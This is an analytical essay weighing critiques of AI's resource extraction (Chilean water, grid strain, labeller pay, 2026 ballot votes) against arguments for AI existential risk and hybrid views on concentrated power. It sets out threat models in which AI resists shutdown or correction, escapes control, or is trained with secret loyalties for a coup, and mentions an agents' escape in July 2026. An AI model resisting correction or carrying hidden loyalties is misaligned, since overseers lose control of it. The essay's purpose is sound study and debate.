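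Data centres' share of world electricity use also doesn't show where their demand is concentrated. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that in November the IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, comparable to the demand of Great Britain. In some of the main growth markets, the planned projects would together need more power than today's local peak demand, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese account of the same outlook. Developers won't build all of them. But *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN Economic Commission for Europe warned in September that companies in many regions were building data centres much faster than anyone could build the grids to supply them.

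A data centre's effect on its neighbours' electricity prices depends on the grid. Where there is spare supply, a large and steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs of power stations and lines. Where supply is tight, new plants are needed, and regulators decide whether the data centre or all customers pay for them. The IEA considers higher prices avoidable but a real risk, because data centres are built faster than power lines and their owners often ask for bigger connections than they need at first. The extractivist account is therefore more convincing about local effects than global ones.

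### Water, and the error in *Empire of AI*

Hao's best-known example of extraction was a data centre that Google proposed for Cerrillos, a district of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. The country was nine years into a severe drought. A local group called MOSACAT read Google's 347-page environmental filing and found that the site could draw 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this was more than a thousand times what the population of Cerrillos used.

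Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, calculated in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* that the book's figure for Cerrillos came to 0.2 litres of water a day per resident, far less than a person needs to drink to survive. He guessed that someone had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger.

He was right. Hao (2025) explained that a Chilean government document had printed the wrong unit, took responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense, and thanked him. In the correct unit, residents used about 5.1 billion litres in 2019, and Google's site could have used about 5.3 billion a year. The ratio was 1.045, so in the corrected sentence the data centre still uses more water than the people of Cerrillos, but no longer a thousand times as much.

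Masley and Hao still disagree about the 169 litres, the most Google could have drawn. Masley points to a Google site in Oregon that had the same limit and used about a fifth of it. At that rate, the Chilean site would have used about a fifth as much water as the residents of Cerrillos. He adds that the local water system serves some 650,000 people and estimates that the site would have increased demand on it by 3 per cent. (His annual total contains an error, and his daily figure gives slightly less than 3 per cent.) Hao replies that nobody knows how much of its limit an unbuilt data centre would use, and that companies can ask for a higher limit later. Amazon, for instance, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the limit at three existing data centres by 48 per cent.

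Hao's "could use" is accurate, and the permit limit is a fair measure of what residents were being asked to risk in a drought. But it is a poor estimate of what the site would have used in a normal year. Myle, in *Chile’s AI Data Centers Are Draining Ancient Wetlands Dry*, reports that another Google data centre in Chile used 461 million litres in 2024, less than a tenth of the Cerrillos limit, though a comparison between different sites is only suggestive.

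Hao corrected a second passage in the book, which had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027. Hao was citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside, who had given that figure for water *withdrawn* from rivers and other sources. Power stations return most of the water they withdraw. The researchers estimated that about a tenth as much would evaporate and so be lost to the local supply. Much of that evaporation happens at power stations rather than data centres.

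For the United States, Willison (2025) quotes Masley's estimate that all data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, when the country consumed about 132 billion. That is about 0.2 per cent, and most of it supported the ordinary internet. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* concludes that the industry deserves reproach for some things, but not for wasting water. That is probably right for whole countries, but in a dry district with one aquifer it depends on how much water the local supply can spare.

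The correction damages Hao's argument more than a single wrong number usually would, because Cerrillos was the book's main example of a data centre threatening people's water, and it supported a comparison with colonial plunder. A data centre that used as much water as a thousand towns would justify that comparison by itself, but one that might add 3 per cent to the demand on a water system looks more like an ordinary planning dispute, which a government could reasonably decide either way. The correction does not affect the complaint about consent. Residents learned what a foreign company wanted from their water supply because volunteers read a very long document.

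Masley's calculation was correct, though he belongs to effective altruism, a movement that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres regard as part of the problem. He later praised Hao for answering so directly, and the exchange improved the book.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that the industry lost 40 of them.

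*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the voters' concerns as electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought it for years before the rest of the country noticed.

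Data centres were also an issue in statewide races. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico had called for ending their sales-tax exemption, which the research group Good Jobs First projects will cost the state close to $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes El Paso organiser Matthew Rodriguez, who said rural voters understood that the people closing their schools for lack of money were also giving billions to data centres.

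Forty out of 41 is a lopsided result, but it doesn't measure national opinion, because campaigners tend to get measures onto the ballot where people are already angry, and towns that welcome a data centre have little reason to hold a vote. Candidates like Talarico also ran on other issues. Still, the results show that campaigns based on complaints about bills, land and taxes can defeat a very rich industry locally. These complaints are also the most consistent with the figures above, since they concern particular grids and budgets rather than the world's water.

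### Whether "extraction" describes anything special to AI

Much of what these writers describe also applies to other industries. Copper and lithium go into cars, phones and power lines. The Echo's path from mine to dump is roughly that of any cheap speaker. Sama's employees did similar work at similar pay for a social network. Hao objected that more than 80 per cent of Uruguay's fresh water goes to industry, mostly to farming for export, and Masley answered that the split is about the same in almost every country. These objections apply to how the world economy treats poor places, and AI is a recent and fast-growing example.

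AI servers draw power in a way that few other grid customers do. By 2027 a single rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could use as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA, and the load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second.

Data is the most distinctive input, and "extraction" describes it least well. Copying a novel to train a model doesn't use the novel up, as mining uses up a copper deposit. But the author loses a fee, a say in how others use the work, and perhaps future customers, if the model can write passable novels. Authors have gone to court over these losses. The remedy for them is payment or consent, whereas the remedy for a drained aquifer is to pump less. "Extraction" covers using things up, polluting, underpaying and taking without permission. The word is useful for drawing attention to who is harmed, but a regulator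 would have to separate these harms before writing a rule.

### Whether a supply chain can answer a forecast

Wages at Sama and water in Cerrillos do not affect how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. A company can underpay its labellers and also build a dangerous system. For the most part, the extractivist account therefore competes with existential risk for concern but does not rebut the argument for it.

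The supply of equipment and energy affects how fast the danger could arrive. Unlike a fictional superintelligence that improves itself overnight, a real AI system needs chips, gas turbines, transformers and people to connect them. The IEA found shortages all along this chain, including a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, which it expects to last until at least the end of 2027. It thinks these bottlenecks have made its more aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely. That offers some reassurance, but not a great deal, to people who fear a sudden leap in AI's abilities. The agency thinks electricity demand could rise faster than it projects after 2030, once suppliers catch up. And the energy needed for each task is falling steeply, so developers can get much more out of the same power supply every year.

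The extraction accounts and the existential-risk arguments differ more clearly in their remedies than in their forecasts. A company could meet nearly every demand in the extraction accounts by running its data centres on new wind farms, recycling its cooling water, paying its labellers well and buying a licence for every book, but its models would be just as dangerous as before. A six-month pause on training larger models would not have helped a labeller earning $1.32 an hour.

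The two groups can still help each other oppose particular data centres, since both have reasons to want fewer of them, but the alliance is fragile. If a developer offered to pay the neighbours' electricity bills, a resident who had voted no because of the cost might change sides, but the offer would give someone who fears extinction no reason to do so.

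## The case against the critique from people who take extinction risk seriously

People who fear that AI could cause extinction can accept most of what the critics say about wages in Nairobi, electricity bills and who owns the data centres, but they object to the claim that their warnings are a distraction or a sales technique. Some of their replies concern the logic of the critics' argument and would hold whatever AI can do. Others depend on the danger being at least plausible, so this section begins with their reasons for worrying.

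### Why they think a catastrophe is possible

People could cause a disaster by misusing AI, even if the AI had no aims of its own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who used a drug-design program to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its journalists asked in private named as their greatest fear a germ that spreads too quietly and quickly for anyone to stop.

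The argument about losing control of AI is longer. In outline:

1. Companies build systems more capable than people at planning, persuasion and research. AI that improves AI could make this happen fast, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965.
2. At least one of these systems has aims its makers did not intend. Saying exactly what we want is hard, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold, and training rewards only what developers manage to specify.
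3. Instrumental convergence leads the system to gather resources and to resist people's attempts to switch it off or change it.
4. The company uses the system anyway, because a rival would otherwise get ahead.
5. People notice too late to regain control.

The step about competition comes largely from people inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has called racing ahead at all costs "absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

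The argument for catastrophe requires all five steps to hold, so modest disagreements about each one produce large differences in the final estimate. Someone who gives each step a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up with about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. At 80 per cent a step the result is 33 per cent, and at 30 per cent it is about a quarter of 1 per cent. This explains some of the spread in experts' estimates, and a sceptic could usefully challenge the probability given to any of the steps.

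None of the steps in the argument depends on a particular date. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Stuart Russell replied, in interviews introduced by Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI would deserve a great deal of work even if it were 30 years away. The disappointment also didn't last long. By July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement, said that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research.

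### Where a warning comes from

The standard reply to this critique is that who gains from a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Timnit Gebru came close to it in 2023 when, as Swoboda and colleagues report, she questioned warnings from people who had invested heavily in AI companies.

That reply is correct, but it applies to less than the people who use it sometimes suppose. If a chief executive says AI is dangerous and gives no reasons, listeners have only his word to go on, and his interests affect how far they should trust it. If he gives an argument, they can examine its steps without knowing who wrote them. Gebru's suspicion is therefore a good reason to discount p(doom) figures from executives, but not to reject the argument about unintended aims. The AI Now Institute mostly avoids the fallacy because its main claim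 is about how the warnings benefit the companies, and a true warning could benefit them as much as a false one.

Swoboda and colleagues add that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did, so it is odd for an industry to advertise its own risks. The comparison is imperfect because calling an AI model dangerous also suggests that it is capable, which can make it more attractive to customers, whereas people didn't buy cigarettes because they were deadly.

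A better reply is that the worry is older than the companies. Good's paper appeared fifty years before OpenAI's founding, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the subject, in 2014. Many of the people who now hold the worry have little commercial interest in it. Yoshua Bengio and Russell are university professors. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying of his employer and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute made the same accusation in nearly the same words the following month. Coxon got a lot of publicity (Fortune (2026) describes a media tour that began the day he posted), but it was not the kind a company would want.

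So the companies' publicists did not invent the idea, but the idea and the companies may still have developed together. In Émile Torres' history, longtermists promoted AGI first and billionaires paid for it afterwards, and some people in the safety field partly agree. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in the field and asked what mistakes it had made. A recurring answer was that the field had supported the leading AGI companies and so helped to start a race. Critics can take this as an admission that the field helped the companies, but the experts who gave this answer still thought AI could cause a catastrophe.

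### A small chance of a very large loss

Suppose a government can afford either a vaccination campaign or a programme of AI safety research. The campaign would certainly save 10,000 lives. The research would lower the chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive by one in 100,000. Eight billion multiplied by one in 100,000 is 80,000 expected lives saved, so by this calculation the research is worth eight times as much as the campaign, even without counting future generations.

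But if the research lowers the chance by only one in ten million, it saves 800 expected lives and the government should choose the vaccinations. The two options are equal if the reduction is 1.25 in a million. Nobody can measure the effect of a research programme anywhere near that finely. The example also shows that p(doom) is the wrong number to argue about when dividing a budget. A minister could believe in a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still buy vaccines if nobody had a proposal that would reduce it.

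The method has a second weakness, long discussed by philosophers. If we always multiply the size of a loss by its probability, a large enough loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. You would then have to give all your money to a stranger who threatened to destroy a trillion lives. People who take extinction seriously mostly answer that they aren't relying on tiny odds. Axios compares a 10 per cent estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Odds that high would justify spending money on the problem without a philosophical argument.

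Price and Connelly, a philosopher and a historian who have each directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, recall a ship's captain who didn't slow down for icebergs and a NASA committee that overruled its engineers about O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. These are good examples of ignored warnings, but the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. Heidy Khlaaf asks for that sort of evidence about AI, so a critic could cite Challenger to support her position.

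The calculation supports working on extinction risk without dropping work on other dangers, since the first researchers on a neglected problem may achieve more than the thousandth on a crowded one. Brookings takes a similar middle position, advising policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks while making sure they understand the existential one.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

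In a 2023 editorial, Nature's editors wrote that talk of an all-powerful machine distracts from present harms. They said it fuels competition between nations, which suits technology companies, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers at Belgian universities, turned this and similar complaints into a formal argument to test it. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.

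For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from anything. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were in other industries' debates too. Companies do respond to present harms that embarrass them, as Google did in 2024 when it took an image generator offline over inaccurate and biased pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

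They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported. That is a fair judgment of the evidence critics had offered, but the paper's own evidence is thin. ChatGPT is a more likely cause of the boom than a one-sentence statement, but both could have contributed, and one governor's decisions are weak evidence about legislatures elsewhere. Their reconstruction also makes the charge harder to prove than necessary by combining four effects into a single premise. A critic who could prove just one of them, such as that executives gained authority, would still have a case. The paper also doesn't address the argument about who owns AI's inputs, which doesn't depend on whether anyone was distracted.

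Swoboda and colleagues admit that there may be some distraction, because some work helps with only one kind of harm. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A laboratory with ten engineers has to choose how many to assign to each kind of work.

They also examine an argument close to DAIR's insistence on "people and corporations". It holds that AI can cause a catastrophe only through human failings such as greed, haste and credulity, so we should deal with those and leave superintelligence alone. They reply that we may need to study the catastrophe to find out which failings matter most. They add that if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings is too general to act on. That is a reasonable answer to the advice, but it doesn't refute DAIR's separate point about who should be held liable.

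Others say that people could refuse to build a superintelligence, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people could refuse to build it, and cite the 2023 pause letter as an attempt to do so. They doubt that people could turn it off, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than humans at persuasion and planning, and could use those skills to stop them. Relying on the definition weakens this argument, because a real system might be brilliant at research and still be unable to stop people from cutting its power. Supporters of the argument need to show that the systems likely to be built would have the particular skills needed to escape human control.

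### Which companies the rules would bind

The rules proposed in response to extinction warnings would restrict the largest AI companies, which is odd if the warnings were meant to protect them. The pause letter would have kept OpenAI from advancing beyond GPT-4 for six months, while every competitor below that level could have caught up. The California bill that Newsom vetoed targeted the largest models, and he said it might burden the state's AI companies and overlooked the dangers of smaller models. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, goes much further. It wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and force AI companies to be more open about their work, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

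A rule that applies only above a certain size exempts small developers. This is a strong reply to the claim that safety rules crush start-ups in general. It is weaker for a start-up that hopes to overtake OpenAI, because that start-up will one day cross the threshold. The reply also doesn't show that companies want the rules they praise in public. Their lobbying records are the evidence to check for that.

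### What surveys of researchers show

Both sides cite surveys of AI researchers, and the results appear to conflict because the questions differ. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of 1,321 answers as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the question named no mechanism and invited "baseless speculation". Katja Grace, who led the survey, said that at least one survey should include such a question.

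O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked something else. Their team at University College London received 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024, and 3,718 of those researchers answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team then sorted the answers into about fifty categories, including these:

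| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental damage | 1.3% |

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's write-up of the results for the British research programme RAI UK, calls the 3.4 per cent figure for existential risk a "clear corrective to the media hype". The figure does correct the belief that most researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But the question allowed only one answer, so it measured each respondent's main concern and not what else they believed. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and expects misinformation to get worse this year could sensibly write "misinformation". Her estimate would count toward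 the median in the AI Impacts survey, but she would not be among the 3.4 per cent who named existential risk.

If the table were evidence of which risks are real, it would also be grounds for dismissing the critics' concerns. Hardly more researchers named concentrated power than extinction, and fewer than one in twenty named bias. Each camp's concerns are also split across several categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment total at most 10.4 per cent, while concentrated power and complaints about profit and technology companies total at most 9.2 per cent. The true totals may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. About 95 per cent of the people invited didn't complete the survey, and it closed two years before the OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and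 catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though people can want that for reasons other than extinction, such as fear for their jobs.

Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 responded. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, a coherent position that rarely features in the public argument.

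Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The tool view was more common among people who knew little of the safety literature. For example, 41 per cent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the term well. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

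Field's data only weakly support the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle to taking the risks seriously. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of -0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Part of that correlation may arise because people who are already worried are more likely to read about the risks. Field also gave his respondents short passages to read, some of them arguing for the danger, and their opinions barely changed. Five minutes of reading can't replace proper study, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one would expect it to have some effect.

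### Money, and odds that nobody can check

The critics' reply about money applies to much of the evidence in this section. Risto Uuk, the second author of the paper on the distraction argument, works at the Future of Life Institute. A fellowship programme paid for Field's survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in it. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey. The Future of Life Institute was the funder and partner for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 security specialists.

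Meredith Whittaker's argument about technology companies and universities applies here. Funders rarely have to buy a particular answer, because they can choose which questions to fund. A field whose donors fear extinction will produce many surveys about extinction and few about wage theft, though each survey may be honest. The remedy is to check the work, as the safety side recommends for its own warnings, and this applies to the critics' work too. O'Donovan and colleagues end their paper by urging policymakers to stop speculating about future risks, but a survey of worries cannot establish that policymakers should stop.

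The complaint about probabilities is harder to answer. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the same technology as Hinton, puts it at practically zero. Estimates from people who have worked at the leading companies also vary widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists about 50 per cent, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, provided that nobody regulates or slows AI. We can score a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on the days she gives a 10 per cent chance. There is no such record for extinction, and humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade.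 Axios observes that inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A figure used that way shouldn't go into a calculation as if someone had measured it.

People who take the risk seriously reply that a government can't avoid guessing the probability. Doing nothing makes sense only if the chance is low, and LeCun can't check his number any better than Yampolskiy can. They are right, so both sides need evidence about the separate steps. Engineers can test some of these now by checking whether a model exploits gaps in its containment, behaves differently when it detects a test, or resists correction. Khlaaf would want those results compared with an agreed limit, and anyone who believes the 10 per cent estimate should want the same.

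## Positions that treat concentrated power and catastrophe as one problem

Some researchers and campaigners fear both extinction and the power of AI companies. They connect the two fears in different ways and want governments to do different things.

### Present harms as a cause of collapse

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking control, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares it to climate change, where each emission seems minor. On this view, the harms that Timnit Gebru studies could help cause the catastrophe Geoffrey Hinton fears, though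 Hinton called them less "existentially serious" than his own concerns.

Kasirzadeh borrows her mechanism from systems analysis, which researchers have used to study power grids and financial markets. A small disturbance spreads through connected parts, feedback enlarges it, and past some threshold the whole system changes. Her illustration is set in 2040:

1. Personalised propaganda and deepfakes leave people unable to agree on what is true.
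2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack infrastructure.
3. Governments watch everyone, so citizens censor themselves and stop trusting institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A handful of conglomerates control AI and resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income.
5. An AI-driven attack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread, distrust hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

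The critics already work on most of the conditions that lead up to the attack, including concentrated power. If the conglomerates paid the tax, society would be better able to withstand the blackout.

The argument is weakest in the step from collapse to permanent collapse. Civilisations have fallen before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute. She gives no probability and calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

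### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without a sudden shock. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice help, but the need for human labour may matter more, and we overlook this need because we have never seen a society that could do without it.

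In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People can buy coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, workers lose their wages and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

The argument about governments relies on a comparison with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. A government that depends on taxing wages loses money when its citizens are ill, badly educated or on strike. One that sells oil can neglect them and still collect its revenue, and Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same of a government funded by taxes on AI profits. Such a government might also not need human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

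Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would make citizens depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They expect limits on what AI may decide to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because a company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. Their more modest proposals include measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

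Kulveit and colleagues disagree with the concentrated-power critique about who ends up in control. Other researchers had warned that AI could enrich a small group of owners. Kulveit and colleagues add that the owners could lose control too, because they would hand decisions to AI systems too fast and complex to oversee. England's landed aristocracy also started the industrial revolution in a strong position, but it lost power to entrepreneurs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, splitting three AI companies into thirty would not solve the problem, since all thirty would face the same pressure to replace people with AI.

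The argument that people are protected when their work is needed probably overstates how much protection this gives them. OpenAI needed its Kenyan labellers, but they had very little bargaining power. Workers also need unions, other job offers or laws that protect them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual accounts, including Kasirzadeh's, assume uninterrupted technological progress. For Kulveit and colleagues, much would depend on when progress stopped. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. An early stall might therefore leave workers better off, but one near the end might come too late to prevent the collapse. The model also implies that a few years of rising wages wouldn't refute their argument.

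### A small group seizing power

Tom Davidson and colleagues made the most direct connection between concentrated power and catastrophe in 2025, in *AI-enabled coups*. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with it. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove that need:

- A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
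- Someone at an AI company trains models to be secretly loyal to him, and the army or civil service later adopts them.
- A few insiders keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

A permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe. Market concentration matters to Davidson and colleagues in a way it does not to Kulveit and colleagues, because nobody can check a company that is far ahead of its rivals. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, giving several parties access to the strongest systems, and having governments buy critical AI from more than one supplier.

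The argument in *AI-enabled coups* complicates the usual case for safety research, because AI that more reliably does what its owner wants is also more useful to an owner who wants a coup. One reader objected in a comment that a human coup and an AI takeover are not necessarily alternatives, since the first could lead to the second. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check.

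### One set of companies to blame for both

Some writers on the left treat the two concerns as one political problem. One argument in Current Affairs is that a product shouldn't exist if its makers think it could wipe out humanity. Readers can accept this without estimating the odds of extinction. If executives believe their warnings, they are endangering people who never agreed to it, and if they don't, they are deceiving the public.

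Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, likewise objects that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent. Torres, who co-authored the TESCREAL theory with Gebru, rejects longtermism but still thinks AI is very dangerous. Akrawi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writing after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, contrasts private ownership with collective risk. A post on Cal Newport's website, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, criticizes AI companies for building tools "they explicitly describe as weapons". It endorses a consumer boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI and suggests that Congress act next.

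Executives can answer that a less careful rival would go ahead without them, but that is also a reason for a rule that binds all of them. Quoting executives' own words is less effective against a company whose head denies the danger. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of three AI companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity* (Obeidallah, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had published a 6,500-word essay that same day disputing predictions of doom. Sanders would need evidence about the technology to persuade him.

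Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Nationalisation would take AI from them but give it to the state, which already commands the police and the army. Anyone persuaded by Davidson and colleagues would ask who could stop a president from misusing it.

### Proposals for a joint agenda

Others want the two camps to work together without first agreeing on a theory. In "AI safety on whose terms?" (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that technologists alone should not decide which risks count, and that researchers should study AI together with the people and institutions around it.

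In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) treat the two camps as stereotypes that distort the debate. They point out that people in both camps want stronger regulation, distrust companies' commitment to ethics and worry that today's design flaws will be hard to reverse. They suggest that governments assign different risks to different departments, that researchers test disputed claims together, and that people say publicly when they agree with the other side. Their examples of cooperation include open letters on non-consensual deepfakes and on legal protection for independent evaluators.

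Bristow and colleagues attribute the quarrel partly to a root disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, which affects how people would divide money and how far they trust one another. They also accept that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies whether or not the risk is real, and report that some critics want the other side to admit this before cooperating. Feelings were strong enough that they withheld some of their references to protect individuals.

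### Where the remedies fit together and where they clash

| Remedy | Effect on corporate power and present harms | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can find discrimination and undocumented data | Can find dangerous abilities and hidden loyalties |
| Incident reports | Reveal patterns of injury | Give early warning of lost control |
| Liability | Compensates injured people | Deters carelessness, but nobody can sue after extinction |
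| Whistleblower protection | Exposes mistreatment and deception | Exposes concealed dangers or a planned coup |
| Licences for a few developers | Entrench those developers | Make supervision easier |
| Publishing models openly | Helps newcomers and outside researchers | Lets criminals remove safeguards |

Whistleblower protection is the easiest policy for both sides to support. A law protecting employees who publish warnings could cover both a paper on biased language models and a warning about superintelligence, without requiring a regulator to decide which matters more.

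Incident reporting is harder because somebody has to set the threshold. Ackerman mocks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, as though this would permit harming up to 50. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a model need not excuse smaller harms. But a reporting rule with the same threshold would miss a single patient misdiagnosed by a hospital's AI. Separate thresholds would serve both sides at some extra cost, by requiring urgent reports of possible disasters and routine reports of individual injuries.

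Audits and safety tests before release are also of limited use against gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every model did as its users asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread use of AI to job losses and then to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the work would have to come after release, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs. Unions and welfare campaigners already do this kind of work.

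The aims of preventing catastrophe and preventing concentrated power conflict most sharply over the number of developers. Suppose each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of releasing something catastrophic. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 3 per cent with three developers and 63 per cent with a hundred. Someone worried mainly about accidents and misuse would therefore license very few. But with only three developers, each has more power over everyone else, and one can more easily get far enough ahead to attempt a coup.

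Kasirzadeh proposes a two-tier compromise. An international system modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would control the most advanced AI development, while a network of separate bodies would monitor smaller harms in each sector and share their findings. This matches each kind of risk with a suitable regulator, but it leaves open who would restrain the central authority or the few companies it approved.

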